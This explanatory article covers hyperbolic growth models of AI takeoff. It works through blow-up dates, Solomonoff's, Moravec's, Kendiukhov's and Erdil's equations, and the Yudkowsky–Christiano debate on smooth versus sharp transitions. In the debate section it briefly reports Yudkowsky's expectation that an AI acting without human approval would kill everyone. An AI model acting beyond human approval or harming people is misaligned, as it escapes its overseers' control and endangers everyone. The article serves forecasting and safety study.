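# Smooth and sharp transitions in hyperbolic models of AI takeoff

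## Exponential growth, hyperbolic growth and the blow-up date

Hyperbolic models of AI takeoff are mathematical models in which AI systems help build better AI systems, and this feedback drives AI capability to infinity at a finite date. "Takeoff" is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Researchers use the models to study how long takeoff might last and how much warning would come before it. The models use the same growth equation or close variants of it, but differ in how growth becomes hyperbolic. In some, humans do all the research until AI overtakes them, and the growth rule changes at that moment. In others, AI takes over the work gradually, and growth starts to speed up earlier.

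The underlying idea comes from the statistician Irving John Good's 1965 essay *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could in turn design a better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion" but gave no growth equation for it.

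The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff quantified the idea in 1985. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) retells the simplest version in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years and the researchers behind that progress are programs running on the computers. After the doubling they work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on, with infinitely many doublings fitting into four years.

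### Two growth equations

Let A stand for the level of AI capability on some numerical scale. The simplest feedback rule makes the speed of improvement proportional to the level already reached:

dA/dt = kA

Here dA/dt is the speed at which A rises and k is a constant. Dividing both sides by A gives the percentage growth rate, which is always k. The solution is exponential growth, A(t) = A₀e^(kt), where A₀ is the starting level. Because the percentage growth rate is constant, every doubling takes the same time, ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. A stays finite at every date, however large k is.

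Now raise A to a power p above 1. It helps to write p as 1 + ε, where ε is the excess exponent:

dA/dt = kA^(1+ε)

The percentage growth rate is now kA^ε, so it climbs as A climbs. Collecting the A terms on one side and integrating gives

A(t) = (A₀^(−ε) − εkt)^(−1/ε)

The bracket starts out positive and shrinks steadily with time. When it reaches zero, A is infinite, and that happens at

T = 1/(εkA₀^ε)

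Growth of this kind is hyperbolic, and T is its blow-up date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. For ε = 1 the curve is an ordinary hyperbola. "Superexponential" is a wider term for any growth whose percentage rate keeps rising, including curves with no blow-up date.

Under hyperbolic growth, each doubling takes 2^(−ε) times as long as the one before. This factor is one half when ε = 1, as in Solomonoff's example, and about 0.76 when ε = 0.39. In both cases the doubling times form a shrinking geometric series with a finite sum, so the curve blows up at a finite date. The table compares three curves that all start growing at 46% a year, with durations in months.

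| Doubling | Exponential | Hyperbolic, ε = 0.39 | Hyperbolic, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 18.0 | 15.8 | 13.0 |
| 2nd | 18.0 | 12.0 | 6.5 |
| 3rd | 18.0 | 9.2 | 3.2 |
| 4th | 18.0 | 7.0 | 1.6 |
| 5th | 18.0 | 5.3 | 0.8 |
| 10th | 18.0 | 1.4 | 0.03 |
| All doublings together | no limit | 66.6 | 26.0 |

In the first row the curves are only a few months apart. An observer with noisy data on a single doubling would struggle to tell the exponential from the hyperbola with ε = 0.39, even though the hyperbola has a blow-up date five and a half years away and the exponential has none.

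### The remaining-time rule

The expression for T contains kA₀^ε, which is the growth rate at the start. Any moment can serve as the start, so at every point on a hyperbolic curve

time left = 1/(ε × current growth rate)

Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) start from the same law in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* to study random variation in the blow-up date. The rule requires only the growth rate of A and ε, which measures how strongly growth feeds on itself, and not the level of A. The growth rate is measured per unit of time, while ε is a pure number. *Hyperbolic takeoff*, an essay from a contest on the forecasting platform Metaculus, notes that replaying human history a thousand times faster would therefore leave its ε unchanged. The essay also applies the rule to the world economy. If output grew by 0.1% a year around the year 1, the time left was 1,000/ε years. An ε of 1 would have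 put the blow-up near the year 1000, which suggests that ε for the economy is less than 1.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) gives a standard worked case for AI. It uses processor performance as a rough stand-in for AI capability and assumes that performance doubles every 18 months. This is growth by a factor of 1.59 a year, or a continuous growth rate of ln 1.59, about 0.46. The rule for the time left uses this continuous rate, not the 59% annual increase. The basic model has ε = 1, so once AI does the research, the time left is 1/0.46, or 2.16 years with the unrounded rate. With ε = 0.39 and the same growth rate, the time left is 5.5 years. The current growth rate alone does not show which answer is right.

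The blow-up date also depends on what the doubling time means. Li and colleagues work through an example with ε = 0.39 and a doubling time of 4.5 months. If the 4.5 months simply expresses the current growth rate as a doubling time, the blow-up is 16.7 months away. If it is how long the next doubling will actually take, the blow-up is 19.0 months away, because growth speeds up during the doubling, so the current growth rate must be lower than in the first case.

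### Why AI research might follow this equation

*What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* (2026), a GovAI paper by Alan Chan, Christoph Winter and colleagues, describes the loop. Only thousands of people work on frontier AI research. Companies can copy AI systems and run them in parallel, so automating the work could add the equivalent of millions more researchers, which would then build better successors. The loop is already partly in place. Anthropic reported that, in August 2026, AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision.

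Getting from this story to the hyperbolic equation takes one substitution. Economists who study innovation often write progress as

dA/dt = δL^λA^(1−β)

where L is the amount of research labour and δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from more labour, and β measures how fast ideas get harder to find. As long as L is a fixed number of humans and β is positive, the percentage growth rate of A falls over time. Suppose instead that AI does all the research and that A measures how efficiently AI software uses computing power. A fixed stock of chips C then supplies research labour L = CA, since twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Putting this into the equation, as Ord does, gives

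dA/dt = δC^λA^(1+λ−β)

This is the hyperbolic equation with ε = λ − β. Li and colleagues get ε = 0.39 by taking λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01 from the central estimates of Chan's group. If ideas get harder to find faster than extra labour can compensate (r = λ/β < 1), ε is negative and there is no explosion. The form of the equation follows from fairly ordinary assumptions, but the sign of ε has to be estimated from data.

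An economic loop, in which higher output pays for more research, may reinforce the software loop. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) include this economic loop and find that growth becomes explosive when the technological and economic loops together outweigh the diminishing returns.

Ord raises a problem with what A means in such derivations. If A is efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the quantity of AI labour. It leaves out whatever the AIs might do to make themselves more intelligent, so Ord regards it as something like a lower bound. But even unlimited labour from one kind of AI might fail at tasks which that kind cannot learn, so A could be infinite while the AI still had quite ordinary weaknesses.

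### What the blow-up date means

Ord doubts that anyone working in the field expects capability to become infinite. Chan's group, like most modellers, reads the infinity as the point where the model breaks down. Something the equation omits must therefore pull growth off the curve by the blow-up date, and this can happen well before then. In 1960 three researchers fitted a hyperbola to world population and got a blow-up date of 13 November 2026, but population growth left the hyperbolic trend around 1970, as Kendiukhov notes.

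Modellers still use curves that reach infinity because a curve that fits only for a short time can describe a lot of growth. In the ε = 1 column of the table, A doubles in the first 13 months, and all later doublings happen in the next 13. A model that held for all but the last few weeks would describe growth by a factor of more than twenty, and Ord would count it a success if it described that growth better than an exponential. Kendiukhov adds that a vertical asymptote is a convenient marker for a change of regime, and borrows the comparison with phase transitions in physics from Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette.

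The blow-up date also differs from the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy or research about as much as the industrial revolution did. Transformative AI requires some finite level of capability, and a hyperbolic curve crosses every finite level before its blow-up date. A real process, however, might stall before reaching the required level.

### Two meanings of "smooth"

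People call a takeoff smooth because of either how growth enters the hyperbolic phase or how it leaves that phase, and the two reasons are unrelated.

The exit from hyperbolic growth is smooth when limits slow growth before the blow-up. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect frictions to bring growth rates down far short of the singularity, which produces an S-shaped curve. The simplest model multiplies the right-hand side of the growth equation by (1 − A/K), where K is a ceiling. Growth is then almost hyperbolic while A is far below K, and it stops at K. The ceiling can have little effect on timing. With ε = 1, an initial growth rate of 46% a year before damping, and a ceiling a thousand times the starting level, A reaches half the ceiling about four days after the date on which the unlimited curve would have blown up. With a ceiling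 only ten times the starting level, the delay is about sixteen days. A limit on speed would matter more. Ord thinks it likely that one round of the feedback loop has some minimum duration, in which case growth could settle into a very fast exponential and the blow-up date would lose its meaning.

The models differ mainly in the entry, and from here on "smooth" refers only to it. Let H be the level of human researchers on the same scale as A. The models treat H as fixed. Let a = A/H be AI's level relative to theirs, and let g be the growth rate of A while humans do all the research. Parity is when AI contributes as much to AI research as humans do, at a = 1.

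With a sharp switch, A grows at the constant rate g until parity and at the rate g × a^ε afterwards. The two rates are equal at parity (a = 1), so the growth rate starts to rise from g without a jump, and its graph has a kink there. Before parity, growth is exponential whatever the value of ε, so data from that period cannot be used to estimate ε. At parity, the time left before the blow-up is 1/(εg), which gives Kendiukhov's figure of 2.16 years.

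With a smooth handover, AI speeds up research before it reaches parity with humans. The growth rate is already above g when a reaches 1, and the graph bends gradually. Kendiukhov concedes that this may be more realistic, since AI could be good at AI development, or work well alongside humans, before it matches them in general. If growth speeds up early, observers could study the coming hyperbola before AI takes over the work.

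The forum post *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* argues that a smooth takeoff may well take less calendar time than a sharp one, because AI contributes to AI development throughout, whereas in a sharp takeoff nobody seriously applies it until near the end.

Whether the difference matters in practice depends on three questions. Does smoothing the entry change the blow-up date, the growth that people see beforehand, or both? What do data on AI research and capability show about the kind of entry now under way and the size of ε? Can anyone forecast the remaining time from such data? The rule divides by ε, so an error in ε changes the predicted date. At a growth rate of 46%, lowering ε from 0.39 to 0.30 moves the blow-up from 5.5 years away to 7.2.

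## The case for a sharp switch when AI replaces its designers

In the loose form of Moore's law, computing power doubles about every two years. People who expect a sharp switch think each doubling takes two years because human engineers need that long to find the next set of improvements. Once programs running on the computers took over this work, the doubling times would shrink, as in the four-year example that Ord retells. The shift couldn't be predicted from the earlier steady doublings, because humans would have been doing the work.

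In *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a message to a futurist mailing list, Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), a writer on AI risk, argued that computer power doubles every two years of work as the researchers experience it, so it becomes infinite four years after programs match human researchers. The economist Robin Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Yudkowsky answered that speed alone was enough, however the difficulty grew. That is too strong, because if each doubling takes more than twice as much work as the last, researchers who double their speed still take longer each time, and growth slows down.

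### Solomonoff's and Moravec's equations

Ord credits the four-year series to Solomonoff, but the original model has different numbers and a more gradual mechanism. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, assumed that the cost of computing halves every four years while humans do the research. Let c be the size of the computer science community, counting both humans and AIs, with c = 1 for the humans alone. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys, also 1 at the start, and let R be the rate of spending on artificial researchers. Then

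dc/dt = Rx

d(ln x)/dt = qc

The first equation describes buying artificial researchers, which get cheaper as x rises. In the second, x grows at a percentage rate proportional to the size of the community. Solomonoff set q to (ln 2)/4, or 0.173, so that humans alone would double x in four years. When there are as many artificial researchers as humans, c is 2 and the doubling time falls to two years.

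For any positive R, c becomes infinite at a finite date. R = 1 means spending enough in a year, at the starting price, to buy the equivalent of the whole human community. Solomonoff put the blow-up at 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 years for R = 0.1 and 21.51 years for R = 0.01. Solving the equations gives dates about a tenth of a year earlier. With a hundredth of the spending, the blow-up takes less than five times as long to arrive, because the falling price offsets most of the reduction.

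Solomonoff guessed that by about 2025, ten thousand machines with the power of a human brain would cost $100 million. Spending $10 million a year on them corresponds to R = 0.1, and the model then reaches infinity about 11 years later. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations break down, and thought the community would very likely grow a hundredfold in those 11 years. His model has a sharp start because no artificial researchers exist before time zero. After that they join the human researchers, and the growth rate rises from its old value without a jump.

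In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec separated the human and machine contributions more cleanly. He let W be the world's knowledge and V be computer speed, and assumed V = e^W, so that each additional unit of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. He then varied who produces the knowledge. The last column of the table shows his equations converted into growth laws for speed alone, so they can be compared with the hyperbolic equation.

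| Who does the research | Growth of knowledge | Speed over time | Growth law for speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans only | dW/dt = 1 | V = e^t | dV/dt = V |
| Computers only | dW/dt = V | V = −1/t | dV/dt = V² |
| Both together | dW/dt = 1 + V | V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1) | dV/dt = V + V² |

The first law is exponential. The second is hyperbolic with ε = 1, and V becomes infinite at t = 0. A sharp switch follows the first law until V = 1 and the second after that. Moravec thought the third law was the most realistic, in which computers gradually overtake humans who keep working at a steady pace.

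He also called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". It treats innovations as independent, like a better sorting algorithm and a better transistor, whose gains multiply. In practice new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching a larger stock of knowledge takes more computation. So he weakened the assumption and found the blow-up surprisingly hard to remove. It survived when V grew only as the square of W, and disappeared when V was simply proportional to W. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, reduced the problem to a single equation:

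dx/dt = x^(1+1/n), with x = 1 at the start

The solution is x = (n/(n − t))^n, which becomes infinite at t = n. Here 1/n is the excess exponent ε. The blow-up comes after one unit of time with ε = 1, after ten with ε = 0.1, and after a hundred with ε = 0.01. Within this family of equations, any positive ε causes a blow-up, though it may come too late to matter.

### Kendiukhov's model, step by step

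Kendiukhov joined the human and machine laws at parity. Before parity, AI capability grows in proportion to its own level and to the intelligence of the engineer, who is human:

dA/dt = kHA

(Kendiukhov writes I for H.) Since H is fixed, this is exponential growth at the rate g = kH. When A reaches H, AI becomes the better engineer and takes the human's place in the equation:

dA/dt = kA²

Both stages fit into one formula, dA/dt = kA × max(H, A), where max(H, A) is the larger of H and A. The switch is sharp entirely because of the assumption that only the better engineer contributes to the pace of research. An AI at 90% of the human level adds nothing, and neither does a human once AI is ahead.

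At parity both equations give a speed of kH², so neither capability nor its speed jumps. But the acceleration doubles, from k²H³ just before parity to 2k²H³ just after, because the engineer is now improving along with the product. On a logarithmic chart, A follows a straight line up to parity and then curves upward from the same slope.

The worked example needs two numbers. The first is the growth rate of processor performance, g = 0.462 as before. The second is the human lead. Published estimates of the brain's computing power run from 3 × 10¹³ to 10²⁵ operations per second, with a median of 10¹⁹, and a leading supercomputer of the time managed about 10¹⁷. That puts humans ahead by a factor of 100. With A = 1 at the start and H = 100, the time to parity is

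ln 100 / 0.462 = 9.97 years

Measuring time t from parity, the second equation has the solution

A = H/(1 − gt)

which is infinite at t = 1/g, the 2.16 years given earlier. The total is about 12 years from 2019, and Kendiukhov gives the date as around 2030.

The time to parity is less certain than the 2.16 years that follow it. A tenfold error in the human lead moves parity by ln 10/0.462, or about five years. At the top of the range for the brain, humans would be 10⁸ times ahead and parity would take 40 years. At the bottom, computers had already overtaken the brain before 2019. The time after parity is the same in every case, so someone who accepts the model could be wrong by decades about when the switch comes and still expect it to be over in about two years.

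For much of those two years, the curve would look unremarkable. Six months after parity, A is 1.30 times the human level, compared with 1.26 on the old exponential. After a year the figures are 1.86 and 1.59, and after two years they are 13 and 2.5.

### Why the earlier trend cannot reveal the exponent

Kendiukhov also solved the model for other exponents. The time from parity to the blow-up is again 1/(εg), where g = kH^ε if the growth rate is continuous at parity. The table applies this formula to the same example.

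| ε | Years to parity | Years from parity to blow-up | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10.0 | 21.6 | 31.6 |
| 0.39 | 10.0 | 5.5 | 15.5 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 2.2 | 12.1 |
| 2 | 10.0 | 1.1 | 11.0 |

All four curves are identical for the first ten years. An observer during that time can measure g, but g = kH^ε, and many combinations of k and ε give the same value. With H = 100, a growth rate of 0.462 fits ε = 1 with k = 0.0046 and ε = 0.1 with k = 0.29 equally well. Kendiukhov points out more generally that for any assumed link between the engineer's intelligence and the growth rate, some value of k will reproduce the observed trend. The data before parity would look the same even if ε were negative and no explosion were coming.

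Kendiukhov hopes for an early bend in the curve, and the paper suggests building a "barometer" to track departures from the exponential. But a bend before parity would also show that the sharp model is wrong. Under a sharp switch, the barometer would show no departure until parity, and with ε = 1 at most 2.16 years would then remain. A forecaster can therefore refute the sharp model in advance but cannot confirm it, because a straight line on the logarithmic chart is consistent with both a coming explosion and a coming slowdown.

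Kendiukhov regards the 12 years as a lower bound, for four reasons:

- The growth rate may rise less than proportionally with the engineer's intelligence, which means ε below 1.
- Humans are probably more than 100 times ahead.
- A computer with the brain's processing power would not automatically have its intelligence.
- Random fluctuations in progress can postpone the blow-up.

All four point to a later date, but Kendiukhov concedes that AI could start helping with research before it reaches the human level, which would bring the date forward. The paper cites chess, where human players assisted by programs have outperformed both humans and programs playing alone. If that happened in AI research, capability would reach the human level in less than ten years, so twelve years is a lower bound only if AI does not help before then.

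### Yudkowsky's argument that trends can break

Kendiukhov assumes the sharp switch, whereas Yudkowsky has argued for one at length. In an online debate with the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky (2021) disputed that smooth growth in the past is a reason to expect a smooth takeoff. Christiano had predicted that world output would double within four years before it first doubled within one. Yudkowsky expected output to keep growing by about 5% a year until an AI killed everyone.

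Yudkowsky's explanation starts with what keeps a trend smooth. World output is the sum of a vast number of activities, and slow adoption and regulation hold back any single invention, so the total tends to return to its trend. AI that designs a vaccine in an hour instead of a day changes little if approval still takes years. Because the smoothness comes from these restraints, it is weak evidence about an AI that can act without waiting for anyone's approval. He thought such an AI would leave the trend and that nothing would push it back.

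The older argument about Moore's law has the same structure. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Yudkowsky's reply to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected Moore's law to continue at its usual pace even after superintelligence. Yudkowsky imagined minds running a million times as fast as ours, which would do a year of thinking in 31 seconds, and asked whether their next generation of chips would still take a year and a half. If thinking were the only input, it would take 47 seconds. Astral Codex Ten points out that other inputs, such as building factories, would then limit the pace. Even so, the example makes it hard to believe that the doubling time would stay the same no matter who did the research.

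Christiano had also written that AI which is mediocre at improving itself will come before AI which is great at it. Yudkowsky replied with the example of nuclear chain reactions, where the multiplication factor is the average number of new fissions that each fission causes. At a factor of 0.999 the reaction dies out, shrinking about 22,000-fold over ten thousand rounds, while at 1.001 it grows without limit, increasing about 22,000-fold over the same number of rounds. The two designs are almost identical, so a mediocre self-improver could precede a great one by a month, or even an hour.

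The comparison shows that a tiny change in a feedback loop can decide whether it fizzles out or explodes, but not that the explosion would be fast. Ten thousand rounds pass quickly in a bomb because each takes a tiny fraction of a second, while a round of AI development has so far taken months. The hyperbolic equation has a similar threshold at ε = 0, but crossing it slightly makes little difference at first. At Kendiukhov's growth rate, an ε of 0.01 puts the blow-up 216 years away, and for decades the curve would be close to the one for ε = −0.01. An abrupt takeoff therefore also requires very short rounds or a large jump in ability from one system to the next.

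Yudkowsky's main example of a large jump is human evolution. A fairly small genetic change to an ape brain produced a species that could build nuclear plants, and no intermediate primate got a tenth of the way there. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for science or technology, so easy improvements in those abilities could go unused for a long time. AI companies, he argued, select for usefulness and would make such improvements early. Yudkowsky granted that this might make the path look different, but maintained that the human case shows a small change in design can produce many abilities at once. Astral Codex Ten concluded that the example is weak evidence. It involves only one species, and Christiano's account explains it without implying that AI must develop in the same way.

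Yudkowsky admitted that he and Christiano both tended to predict the near future by extending straight lines, so ordinary progress in the meantime could not do much to settle their debate. Kendiukhov had found the same problem in the equations.

### The objection that AI helps early

Christiano's main objection is that AI systems become useful for research gradually, and at some point their contribution equals that of humans. Total progress is the sum of the two, so its growth speeds up noticeably around the crossover as the faster-growing part comes to dominate. He asked why AI would overtake human researchers only once it could double its own capability in ten seconds, rather than as soon as it was roughly as fast as they are. He made one exception, saying that a hard takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI for AI research and then suddenly started.

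Computers have long sped up their own improvement. In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post, Yudkowsky supposed that chip engineers at Intel would lose little if they had to work with ten-year-old computers, and invited anyone from the company to correct him. A former Intel engineer did so in the comments. The engineer wrote that more computing power led to faster progress, probably in close to direct proportion, because designing chips depends on simulating them. The engineer added that computers from ten years in the future might run design cycles hundreds of times faster, though much of the physical experimentation behind new manufacturing processes would not speed up. Yudkowsky replied that he had not known how heavily Intel relied on simulation.

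This undermines the first stage of the sharp model, in which growth depends on a fixed human engineer. If computers already contributed to Moore's law, then some feedback existed during the exponential phase without producing a hyperbola. The Intel engineer's account suggests that harder problems absorbed the extra computing power, since design cycles stayed about the same length while chips became hundreds of times more complex. Harder problems could also absorb the extra computing power available to AI researchers.

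Astral Codex Ten applied Christiano's objection to Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code, which probably made AI research slightly easier without putting superintelligence days away. As such tools improve, each breakthrough takes fewer hours of human work, so the hours needed will be close to zero long before they reach it. A defender of the sharp switch would have to claim either that no AI can do two thirds of a research project without being able to do all of it, or that AI will pass through the intermediate levels within days. The first claim looks doubtful, since interns in some laboratories do much of the work but still need a professor for the hardest problems. The second does not fit the years of gradual improvement since Codex.

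A weaker argument for a sharp switch remains, in which AI could do a large share of the work while humans are still the bottleneck on the rest. If AI did its share instantly and the humans moved to the remaining tasks, the 26% share that Anthropic reported for August 2026 would make research at most 1.35 times as fast as without AI. A 90% share would make it 10 times as fast, and a 99% share 100 times, so a steady rise in the share would bring most of the acceleration near the end. Christiano doubted that humans would be such a bottleneck, and expected them to be adding only modestly to output by the time they dropped out. Yudkowsky replied that this was a poor description of how cars replaced horses or how programs overtook humans at Go. But even if Yudkowsky is right about the last few tasks, a tenfold speed-up at 90% would be hard to miss. For progress to look ordinary right up to the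 switch, AI's share of the work would have to jump from a small fraction to nearly all.

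## The case for a smooth handover from human to AI researchers

The Astral Codex Ten post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* supposes that a coding assistant like Codex does 1% of the work of creating a new AI system. A better one might do 5%, a later one 50%, and eventually an AI that can do every task humans can do would do all of it.

Ord uses the term "recursive self-improvement" for the whole range from humans doing almost all the research to AI doing all of it, and no point in that range marks the beginning of self-improvement. If AI's share rises gradually, growth speeds up before AI reaches parity with human researchers.

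### Christiano's argument

Christiano (2018), in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, argued for a gradual takeoff from two claims. The first is that a crude version of a machine is easier to build than a good one, so it comes first. The second is that a crude version of human-level AI would have almost as much effect as a good one, so the world would already be changing fast when the better version arrived. He answered most arguments for a sudden takeoff, including the one about self-improvement, by pointing to a cruder version that comes first. For example, if scaling up a trained model produces a leap, someone will have scaled up a worse model before that.

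The second claim is more doubtful. Christiano himself named nuclear weapons as the biggest exception, and Yudkowsky offered others. As Astral Codex Ten recounts, Yudkowsky pointed out that nobody ran a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95% of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also cited AlphaGo, which played far better than earlier Go programs. Christiano replied that too few people had been working on such problems to fill in the intermediate steps, and he expected fewer jumps if AI attracted trillions of dollars. On this view, progress is smoother where people try harder, so it should be smoother in AI research, which AI companies badly want to speed up, than in a board game.

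Yudkowsky and Christiano did find one forecast to disagree about, which was whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky thought this more likely than Christiano did, and systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Astral Codex Ten had said in advance that such a result should move people slightly towards Yudkowsky's view. A small shift seems right, because a contest score does not measure how much AI contributes to research. Christiano himself had put the chance of a fast takeoff at about a third.

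He also estimated that with only humans doing the research, the efficiency of AI would double about once a year, depending on how investment grew. Once AI did most of the work, it would double perhaps every six months. After that, he expected progress to be roughly hyperbolic.

The factor of two follows from his view of the crossover, because when AI contributes as much as humans do, the total is twice the human contribution.

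Christiano did not fix the exponent of the hyperbola. If the first doubling under AI takes six months and ε = 1, the next takes three months, and the whole series of doublings takes one year. With ε = 0.39, the series takes 25 months.

He had two reasons to expect a hyperbola. First, an economy with energy to spare can grow in proportion to its size without any new technology, and if the larger economy also produces better technology, the exponent rises above 1. Good enough returns to research would have the same effect even without physical growth. His second reason was that growth has accelerated enormously over the long run of history. But world population left its hyperbolic trend around 1970, so the historical argument works only if AI restores the link between a larger economy and a larger workforce. It might, because companies can turn money into more AI workers much faster than rising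 incomes ever produced more people.

### What the doubling test can detect

Christiano predicted that world output would double over a four-year period before it doubled over a one-year period. Astral Codex Ten reported that forecasters gave this a 69% chance after the debate, about four percentage points lower than before.

Requiring a four-year doubling of world output to finish before a one-year doubling begins is a weaker test of gradual takeoff than it looks. On a hyperbola, a four-year doubling ends when 4 × 2^(−ε)/(1 − 2^(−ε)) years remain before the singularity, and a one-year doubling begins when 1/(1 − 2^(−ε)) years remain. The four-year doubling therefore finishes first whenever ε is below 2. World output would also pass the test if it followed Kendiukhov's sharp model, growing at 3% a year until parity and hyperbolically afterwards with ε = 1, since its growth rate has a kink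 but no jump. The test can detect a sudden jump in the growth rate, but it can't distinguish a smooth handover from a sharp switch of Kendiukhov's kind.

World output might fail the test even if AI research passes it. Christiano thought a fast takeoff would most likely happen if investment in AI research never rose above 1% of the economy. AI companies would then be a tiny part of world output when their growth exploded, so the four-year doubling might never appear in world output.

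### Erdil's equations

Ege Erdil wrote the Metaculus essay *Hyperbolic takeoff* in 2022 and put the gradual view into equations. Let x be the output of AI systems, and let f be the resources that people devote to improving them, both as fractions of the present world economy. While humans do the research,

dx/dt = kf^(1+ε)

(Erdil writes r for k and B for ε.) The right-hand side does not contain x, so better AI does not speed up research, and any acceleration comes from people investing more. If f is constant, x rises in a straight line. If f grows at a constant percentage rate, x settles into exponential growth at 1 + ε times that rate.

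In the sharp form, AI that can substitute for people arrives all at once, and its output then counts as research effort:

dx/dt = k(x + f)^(1+ε)

As x outgrows f, this becomes the hyperbolic equation. The switch is sharper than Kendiukhov's, because AI suddenly joins the human researchers instead of replacing them. If x equals f at that moment and ε = 0.5, progress immediately becomes 2.8 times as fast.

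The smooth form adds an exponent ρ that rises over time from 0 to about 1:

dx/dt = k(f + x)^(ρ(1+ε)) × f^((1−ρ)(1+ε))

One can think of ρ as the share of research in which AI can replace people, while the rest depends on human effort alone. The equation reduces to the human-only form at ρ = 0 and to full substitution at ρ = 1. Suppose AI output is nine times human effort and ε = 0.5. Research is then 5.6 times as fast as with humans alone at ρ = 0.5, and 32 times as fast at ρ = 1. The remaining human work limits how much even a very productive AI can speed up research.

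With f fixed and x far above it, the speed of progress is proportional to x^(ρ(1+ε)). The curve is hyperbolic only if this exponent is above 1, which requires

ρ > 1/(1 + ε)

For ε = 0.5, the critical value of ρ is two thirds, and growth does not change abruptly when ρ crosses it. At ρ = 0.7 the exponent is 1.05, and the blow-up is so far off that the curve looks exponential for a long time. The exponent keeps rising as AI takes over more of the work, so growth during the handover does not follow a single hyperbola with one fixed ε.

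Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, derive a similar threshold without assuming fixed exponents. In their model, humans and AI jointly produce better algorithms, and better algorithms produce more capable AI. Growth can sustain its own acceleration if a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency speeds up further improvement by more than 1%, counting every route through which it helps. In their rough calibration, this requires each extra point on an AI capability index from the research group Epoch AI to raise research productivity by at least 15%. Since the launch of coding agents, each point has raised it by about 9%, a figure they think is increasing. If they are right, AI has been speeding up research for some time without yet reaching the threshold, which is how a smooth handover would begin.

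Erdil had too little data to estimate how fast ρ was rising, so he simulated schedules based on different views of when artificial general intelligence (AGI), here meaning ρ close to 1, would arrive. For a wide range of plausible settings, AGI came a year or two before the blow-up, and growth in the last year before it was typically between 30% and 70%. The sharp form, with a pace estimated from spending data and all world output devoted to AI, put the blow-up eight months after AGI. The two models also make different assumptions about resources, so comparing these figures doesn't isolate the effect of smoothing.

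The simulations gave mixed results on Christiano's test of whether a four-year doubling of world output would come before a one-year doubling. Erdil gave a 95% chance that AGI would have a big effect on economic growth years before the blow-up, but only a 50% chance that this test would be met. The chance of an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling was higher, at 75%. On a single hyperbola the two doubling tests always give the same answer, because the curve has the same shape on every timescale. They probably differ here because ρ rises, which makes later doubling times shrink by a larger factor than earlier ones.

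### A worked comparison

To see what smoothing does by itself, everything else has to stay the same. The following calculation is an illustration with assumed numbers. As before, a is AI's level relative to human researchers and g is the growth rate with humans alone:

da/dt = g × a × (1 + a^m)^(1/m)

The last factor is the speed of research compared with humans alone. With m = 1 it is 1 + a, so AI adds to human effort, as in the equation that Moravec thought most realistic. As m gets larger, the factor approaches the larger of 1 and a, giving Kendiukhov's sharp switch. With m = 2, the factor lies between these two values.

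Separating the variables and integrating gives the time left before the blow-up from any level a:

- for m = 1, ln(1 + 1/a)/g
- for m = 2, arsinh(1/a)/g, where arsinh is the inverse hyperbolic sine
- for the sharp switch, (1 + ln(1/a))/g before parity and 1/(ga) after it

The table uses the numbers from Kendiukhov's example, g = 0.462 a year and a = 0.01 at the start.

| | m = 1 | m = 2 | Sharp switch |
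|---|---|---|---|
| Years from start to parity | 8.5 | 9.6 | 10.0 |
| Growth rate at parity | 2g | 1.41g | g |
| Years from parity to blow-up | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
| Years from start to blow-up | 10.0 | 11.5 | 12.1 |

The smoothest handover in the table brings the blow-up forward by 2.1 years. About 1.5 years of that gain come before parity, because AI has already been helping. The rest comes afterwards, because growth is faster at parity and humans keep contributing.

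The time saved by smoothing hardly depends on how far behind AI starts. For m = 1, it is always slightly less than 1/g, which is 2.16 years. If humans were 10⁸ times ahead at the start, the blow-up would be 42 years away in the sharp model and 40 in the additive model. Smoothing therefore makes little difference to a forecast of the date when it is unclear whether parity is ten or forty years away.

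*Modelling Continuous Progress*, a forum post from 2020, reaches the same conclusion with a different model. It starts from an equation in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and lets AI apply a growing fraction of its ability to improving itself. In the notation used here,

dA/dt = A × (c + swA)

where c is a constant human effort and s is the strength of self-improvement. The fraction w climbs from 0 to 1 along an S-shaped curve centred on a chosen level of AI, and an adjustable parameter makes the climb gentle or abrupt. With a gentle climb, AI reached the chosen level at time 1.5 in the model's units, compared with some time after 2 when the climb was a sudden step.

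The post also rescales one run to the world economy, which doubles about every 23 years. In the gradual version, successive doublings take nine years, four years and about one year. In the abrupt version, doublings of 23 years are followed directly by one of about a year. Smoothing looks more important here than in the table, mainly because the abrupt version's growth rate becomes 16 times as high at the moment of the switch under the post's settings (c = 1, s = 5 and a switch at A = 3). The gradual version also starts faster, since its first doubling takes nine years instead of 23.

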